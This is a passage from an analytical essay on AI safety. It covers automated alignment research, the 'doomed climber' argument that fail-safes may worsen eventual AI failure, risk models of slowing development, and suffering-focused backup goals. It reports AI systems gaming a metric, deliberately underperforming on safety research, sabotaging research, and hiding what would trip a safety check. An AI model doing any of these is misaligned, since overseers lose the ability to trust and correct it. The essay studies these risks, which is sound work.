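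A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and didn't do clearly better than guessing. Strong technical ability doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. A model like that could do well in a study like Chen and colleagues' and still choose poor research projects.

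AI systems can show excellent judgement when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments for eight difficult AI research problems, while a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The problems were typical of research at leading AI companies, so the same skill could make AI more capable faster than it makes AI safer.

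Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, studied how models perform without such feedback. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell far behind the researchers in choosing concrete approaches. This is only indirect evidence of poor judgement, since a proposal that nobody published might still have been good.

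### Errors that look like success

People therefore disagree about whether success with the measurable failures will carry over to problems that nobody can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that using each AI to help align the next could fail. An AI might sabotage the research. The people and AIs might fail to find a solution and know it. Or the research might look convincing but contain a systematic error that everyone misses, so that people confidently deploy a misaligned successor.

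They focus on the undetected error because it could happen even if every AI in the chain were trying to help. Alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks that people find hard to supervise, and the low agreement in TASTE before discussion supports this. If experienced researchers working alone hardly agree on which proposal is better, their approval of an AI's research is a weak check on it.

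Supervision can fail even when an agent's work is scored. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact examined its own automated research and found that an agent had spent part of a run gaming its metric. The researcher in charge had missed this despite knowing the task well.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares automated alignment to aircraft automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers tested autopilots thoroughly, but some aircraft still flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as specified. The engineers had been checking whether the automation met its specification, and specialists from outside the field had to show them that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing. A team of AI systems doing alignment research, with the same training and perhaps the same blind spots, might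 be just as slow to question what it is measuring.

AI systems may also sabotage safety research. frmsaul writes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on it, and Britain's AI Security Institute describes tests for such behaviour in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Deliberate underperformance is easier to notice when the task has a score and other models have done better.

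Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the best reply to the worry about undetected errors. It argues that AI systems can do a huge amount of experimental work on the methods people use to evaluate research, including ways to supervise AI, to see inside it and to predict how its training will generalise. This measurable work can help with the unmeasurable problems without solving them directly, by giving people better ways to check proposed solutions. For example, researchers could plant errors in sound papers and have agents improve a checking method until it finds nearly all of them.

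How much this helps depends on whether the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose 10% of an AI's results contain a serious error, and a checking method catches 90% of planted errors without ever rejecting sound work. If it catches real errors at the same rate, about 1% of the results that pass will be wrong (0.01 out of 0.91). If the real errors are of an unfamiliar kind and it catches only 20% of them, about 8% will be wrong (0.08 out of 0.98).

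Carlsmith's reply seems right, because better checking is useful even if it misses some errors, though the work may take longer than the early results suggest. An agent could fit at most 96 half-hour training runs into 48 hours, but Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to measure them. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, the work will need more of the time that a pause could provide.

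### Does alignment need philosophy?

A more radical objection, also from the early forum debates, is that making a superintelligence safe is mainly a philosophical problem. An AI that will shape the long-term future needs good answers about what is valuable, which beings are conscious and how to make decisions, or at least a sound way of finding them. On this view, no series of improvements to supervision will provide either, and even perfect control wouldn't be enough, because the people in control might be selfish or foolish.

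AI assistance might make things worse, because an AI that was very good at engineering but poor at philosophy would bring superintelligence closer without doing much to make it friendly. An AI that could predict what a wise person would conclude after a century of thought might solve the problem, but it would probably be dangerously capable in other ways.

One approach is to divide the work into smaller questions whose answers can be checked. People could ask an AI for a proof that a computer can verify, or ask it to predict which of ten papers they will find most useful and then test the prediction by reading one chosen at random. Other AIs could check each piece, and people could examine a sample. This should work for the mathematical parts of the problem, but it is less convincing for philosophy, where every step of an argument can look reasonable and the conclusion can still be badly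 wrong.

A stronger answer is that the next AI needs to be honest, corrigible and useful for further research, but doesn't need to know what the ideal future is. People could then take their time over the philosophical questions, with its help, before giving any AI power they couldn't take back. Many people are trustworthy colleagues without a settled theory of ethics. Honesty is also at least partly measurable, since deception was one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced.

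This approach only postpones the philosophical questions, and it works only if people can wait for the answers. If a rival is about to build a superintelligence, somebody may have to choose its goals before the answers are ready. A model's honesty is also hardest to measure when the model has a real chance to gain power, which is when honesty matters most.

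## Whether fail-safes make an eventual failure worse or milder

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that if an AI is bound to fail eventually, safeguards that postpone the failure do harm, because the AI will be more powerful when it fails. They present the argument as a puzzle. Its conclusion is hard to believe, so one of the premises is probably false, but it isn't obvious which.

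### The doomed rock climber

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may kill her. So nobody should give her the chalk, even though it is a safety device.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

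- **Certain failure:** the AI will fail at some point. Cappelen and colleagues count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure.
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** we expect the AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we install safeguards than if we don't.
- **Common decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

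A high fall onto pillows might do less damage than a low fall onto spikes, but the argument depends only on higher falls being worse on average.

Suppose an AI becomes more powerful in three stages, and a failure would kill 10,000 people at the first stage, a million at the second and 100 million at the third. Without safeguards, the chances that the first failure comes at each stage are 80%, 15% and 5%, so the expected number of deaths is about 5.2 million. With safeguards, the chances are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the expected number of deaths rises to about 50 million, even though the safeguards prevent three-quarters of first-stage failures.

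The argument applies only to safety measures that help people go on to build something more dangerous. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't do that, but some AI safety work may. Dung and Mai point out that a technique may keep an AI safe up to some level of ability and fail beyond it. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, add that training on human feedback, an alignment technique, has arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI, which pays for more powerful systems. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who proposed if-then commitments, as saying he has to live with the possibility that his impact will turn out to be negative.

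### Can safety improve faster than danger?

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into optimism, holism and mitigation. Optimists deny that failure is certain. It isn't enough for them to say that safeguards will make disasters rarer, because a longer wait for the next disaster means a more powerful AI when it comes. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

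- **Bottlenecking:** every safeguard depends at some point on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a physical switch, and these can only become so reliable.
- **Perfection barrier:** near-perfect safety takes very fine control, while damage takes hardly any. Hitting a target a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard for a dart player, but a wild throw can still hurt someone.
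- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** AI could help to make AI safe, but its power to protect and its power to harm won't grow exactly in step. Sooner or later harm will get ahead for a while, and the later this happens, the worse the result.

Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year, the chance that the AI ever fails is just under 2%, however long people use it. Bottlenecking implies that the risk can't keep halving. If it stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, failure is almost certain eventually, but the chance is only about 1% in any one century and about 39% over 5,000 years. So bottlenecking makes failure nearly certain only if the risk stays fairly high or lasts for a very long time.

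The perfection barrier matters less for crude safeguards. Cutting power to a building doesn't require fine control, though people have to choose the right building and get there in time.

Two of the three philosophers later co-wrote *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), which describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that does. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 10% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 66% (0.9⁴). With 50% for each, it is about 6%, and with 90%, it is 0.01%.

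Rory Svarc objected that the paper hadn't shown that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in *Responses to Critics* that they had given reasons to lower the probability of successful alignment but hadn't tried to prove that it would fail. Their reply is consistent with the climber argument, because an AI could kill 10,000 people without destroying humanity. But anyone who thinks extinction is avoidable has a reason to want safeguards that might help prevent it.

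The argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose that without safeguards an AI will fail early and kill 10,000 people, and nothing worse will ever follow. With safeguards, it might fail later and kill 10 million. The safeguards then do more harm than good unless they bring the chance of the later failure below 1 in 1,000. The example's weak point is the assumption that nothing worse will follow the early failure.

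### Does an early failure prevent a later one?

A climber who breaks her leg stops climbing, at least for a while, but if an AI killed 10,000 people, its developer and the developer's rivals might carry on.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you obviously should, even though the first attack will then be on the town and kill far more people than an attack on the village would have. Holists likewise argue that the total harm from AI matters, not just the harm from the first failure.

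Cappelen and colleagues reply that real cases are less clear. Nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing small accidents could also make AI look safe, attract more funding and bring the final disaster sooner. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

A little algebra helps here. Let D be the number of deaths in the final catastrophe and d the number in the early failure. Let q be the chance that the early failure leads people to prevent the catastrophe, and p the chance that they prevent it in the time that safeguards provide. The expected number of deaths is

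d + (1 − q)D without safeguards, and (1 − p)D with them.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, D is so much larger than d that safeguards are better whenever p is noticeably greater than q. The disagreement is then about whether extra time or an early disaster would make people more likely to avert extinction.

*AI Survival Stories* argues that preventing a small disaster can lead to a worse one. In one scenario, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI development, and a few years later a more powerful AI gets past the technology and destroys humanity. The paper considers accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban on dangerous research. For example, the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them.

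This is a change of emphasis from the climber paper, in which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne called it "somewhat naive" to expect that a serious first failure would end all climbing, though they admitted they had no decisive argument against it. There is little evidence from AI itself. The kill-switch bill that followed the break-in at Hugging Face was still in committee in mid-September, but the break-in was far smaller than the incidents these philosophers have in mind.

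Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone should rely on accidents. An accident would have to be alarming enough to unite the world but not so bad that people couldn't recover. Such an accident might never come, because a misaligned AI could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Preventing small accidents also teaches people how to prevent large ones. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never happen. In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they don't support causing or allowing accidents. They want people to work harder to turn accidents into effective policy when they happen.

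People can do that and still install fail-safes. A safeguard that stops an AI from destroying a city also produces evidence that the AI tried to. *AI Survival Stories* accepts that near-accidents might be enough to bring about a ban, so the people in its scenario could have saved the city and then publicized the attempt. But the company would have to report the attempt, and it might prefer to keep it quiet.

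Cappelen and colleagues consider two other holist replies. One is that a worse fall teaches the climber more. They answer that if safeguards make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. Their answer assumes that she learns nothing between climbs. The other reply is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. They find this too speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. This second dispute is mainly about whether to build powerful AI at all, since its builders could get most of the benefits even with fail-safes in place.

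### If harm has a ceiling

A fall from 1,000 feet is no worse for the climber than a fall from 500, because either will kill her. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if harm has a maximum, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal.

If an AI can already kill everyone and is certain to do so eventually, a safeguard that delays extinction by ten years doesn't make the failure worse, and it gives people ten more years of life. *AI Survival Stories* also says that if every route to survival fails, people should want the end to come later. The case for the safeguard is stronger if people might be able to use the ten years to prevent the failure.

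The argument is therefore strongest against safeguards on AI that can't yet cause extinction, if those safeguards encourage developers to build AI that can. It gives no reason to remove safeguards from AI that is already that dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that harm from AI has a maximum, because an AI could do something worse than kill everyone, such as torture people forever. If that is a serious possibility, delay could still make the outcome worse.

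### Time spent making failure less likely

People might use the extra time to make failure less likely, as the scaffolding claim assumes. That could defeat the argument even if the comparison premise is true. Suppose that without safeguards, an AI is certain to fail and kill a million people. With safeguards, it has only a 10% chance of failing, but it would be more powerful when it failed and would kill five million. Expected deaths fall from a million to 500,000. The comparison premise is only about how powerful the AI is when it fails, so it leaves out the 90% chance that the AI never fails.

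How much time helps depends on how much people learn. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the monthly risk of catastrophe as

(h + kv)e⁻ˢ,

where h is the danger of having an AI of a given ability in use, v is how fast ability is rising, k is the danger from each unit of increase, and s is the stock of safety knowledge. Going more slowly gives s more time to grow, but it also means more months of exposure to h. If safety research taught people nothing, delay would only add to the danger. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research using 5% of a company's computing power cuts the risk at every later stage by nearly two-thirds.

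The scenario starts when AI can automate the engineering involved in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. If three companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Requiring each company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk to 53.6%. A shared limit on the pace of research, which stretches the period to 69 months, lowers it to 4.1%. Slowing down and learning along the way therefore helps far more than devoting extra computing power to safety.

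Computing power keeps growing while a company waits, so waiting sets it back less. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late can then follow the same development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. In one version of this plan, the company first puts everything into safety research and then develops its AI at the usual pace, which leaves a risk of about 8%.

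These figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, and the evidence from automated alignment research covers mainly the failures that tests can measure. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts, so it rules out inevitable failure from the start.

A pause avoids the comparison premise more directly. In a LessWrong discussion of the climber paper, one commenter objected that it overlooks pausing, the main measure that people like Yudkowsky now want. A pause is like persuading the climber to wait at four feet while someone fits ropes. She gets no higher, so a fall would be no worse. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Anyone who finds it convincing should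 therefore prefer halting development to adding safeguards that let it continue. But it is hard to get people to stop. Dung and Mai observe that AI with 2010-level capabilities couldn't cause a catastrophe, but that too many people would gain from building something better.

### Putting a net under the climber

Mitigators accept that an AI failure will happen and try to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues count containment and safe interruption as mitigation, so boxes and off switches fall into this category. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug for an infection that an AI is about to cause, unless it encourages people to build more powerful AI.

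They doubt that mitigation would do much against a final catastrophe, for the same three reasons they give against optimism. The people and devices involved are fallible, even a good balance between damage and protection will eventually fail, and undoing damage takes more precision than causing it. It is easy to make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone but very hard to cancel it, and nothing brings back the dead. This comparison fits cleaning up after a disaster better than it fits an off switch, which could stop an AI before most of the damage had happened.

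Mitigation might make things worse by changing when failures happen. If it delays them, the AI is more powerful when it fails. If it only makes their timing more variable, the average harm can still rise. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average wait is still five years, but the average harm is 34 units (the average of 4 and 64). Cappelen and colleagues give no evidence that real safeguards make the timing of failures more variable.

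They also concede that if someone fixed handles to the cliff, the climber would be less likely to fall, and could grab one on the way down if she did. She might climb higher and still be better off. Many fail-safes resemble handles. If a safeguard postpones a failure until the damage would be ten times as great, it has to reduce that damage by more than 90% to leave people better off. An off switch that still worked could easily do this. The danger is a safeguard that contains a weak AI well enough to reassure everyone, then fails when the AI is strong. Several layers of safeguards could fail in the same way if they all share a weakness.

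### Fail-safes against suffering

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) uses "fail-safe" for measures that make a failure less bad. If people lose control of an AI, a fail-safe in this sense reduces the suffering the AI causes. Such measures may not prevent extinction, but Gloor writes that even if the world ended, "it could have been (much) worse".

Gloor values fail-safes anyway because the paper gives priority to preventing suffering. From that point of view, the greatest danger is a future with enormous suffering, and extinction is a lesser concern. A superintelligence might spread through space and use the resources of whole galaxies. Even if it was indifferent to people, it might run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious minds, or build workers that could suffer. Nobody knows whether these simulations or workers would be conscious, but there could be astronomically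 many of them.

Gloor also thinks it may be easier to avoid the worst futures than to achieve the best one. A very good future requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, know which values it should have, know how to give it those values, and avoid many errors that are hard to foresee. If each had an independent 70% chance of going right, all four would go right only 24% of the time. In 2016 few people were working on making the other cases less terrible, and Gloor expected people with almost any values to support that work or at least not object.

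### Near misses

Alignment work that almost succeeds might cause more suffering than no alignment work. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no goals involving conscious beings. But if developers try to build an AI that fills the universe with happy people, and make a mistake in defining what is good for people, the AI might fill the universe with miserable people instead. Gloor calls outcomes like this near misses.

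Suppose alignment research makes both a friendly AI and near misses more likely. Suppose also that a backup measure catches most of the near misses, and that the result in those cases is no worse than an ordinary extinction.

| Outcome | Little alignment research | More alignment research | More research and a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Extinction | 89% | 60% | 68% |
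| Near miss | 1% | 10% | 2% |

Suppose someone cares only about avoiding bad outcomes. Without a backup, they would prefer little research to more research if they thought a near miss was more than about three times as bad as extinction. With the backup, they would prefer more research unless they thought a near miss was more than 21 times as bad. But the backup does not make a friendly AI more likely, and in this example it makes extinction slightly more likely.

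The figures are invented, and nobody knows how likely near misses are. Gloor doesn't conclude that people should give up alignment research, but recommends working first on the problems that could lead to the worst near misses and comparing methods of giving an AI values by how badly each could go wrong. Gloor also asks whether corrigibility would help. It might, because if an AI lets people correct it, they could stop it before a mistake in its values had spread very far.

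### Backup goals and dummy goals

A backup goal is a second, simpler goal that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety criteria. For instance, developers might give an AI the main goal of helping people live well, with a check on whether its plans would create large numbers of suffering beings. If the plans failed the check, the AI would switch to a less ambitious goal.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gloor explains that a modest goal isn't automatically safe. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to turn nearly everything into paperclips, which leaves few resources for simulations. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip might still take over whole galaxies to be sure of protecting it. It would then have vast resources and no use for them except studying possible threats, perhaps by simulating conscious minds. A backup goal should therefore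 also give the AI a reason to use few resources. Shutting down, as in Conitzer's safety valve, is one imperfect candidate.

Dummy goals are for researchers who don't expect their AI to become dangerous. While they are testing a system, they give it a goal that meets three conditions:

- It is easy to program.
- It is interesting enough for researchers to set the AI harder and harder problems and measure its progress.
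- If the AI unexpectedly goes through a hard takeoff, the result is fairly harmless.

Gloor doesn't give an example, but proving as many theorems as possible would meet the first two conditions. However, a superintelligence might seek to use every computer in the world to do it. Proving a fixed list of theorems and then shutting down would probably be better, although the AI might still seek extra computers to check its proofs.

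### Choosing the trigger and persuading developers

The criteria that trigger a backup goal limit how useful it can be. Gloor names two difficulties: finding criteria that people with different values can accept, and making sure the backup takes over in the right circumstances.

Suppose the trigger in the table catches eight of the ten near misses in every 100 cases, but also wrongly fires on six of the 30 friendly AIs. If the backup goal leads to extinction, the trigger prevents eight near misses but causes 14 more extinctions, six of which replace a good future. This is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a near miss is at least 1.75 times as bad as extinction. Gloor might accept this trade-off, but most people who want fail-safes to prevent extinction would not.

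The AI may also interfere with the trigger. While it is pursuing its main goal, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to stop another goal from replacing that one, so it might hide whatever would fail the check. To prevent this, developers would need something like Armstrong's indifference, which has its own problems. They would also have to write criteria that detect a mistake in the main goal without repeating it. If they misunderstood what makes a life good when they wrote the goal, they might make the same mistake in the check.

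Developers also have to install these measures. Gloor expects this to be easiest with near misses, because developers who are trying to align an AI already know about the risks and may welcome a safety net. Developers who take no precautions are harder to persuade, and Gloor suggests approaching them early, while they still think a hard takeoff is very unlikely. At that stage they give up little by adding a dummy goal, but they also see little need for one. A modern AI company would give up much more, because it trains its models on the work that customers pay for and would learn very little from a harmless puzzle about how well they do that work.
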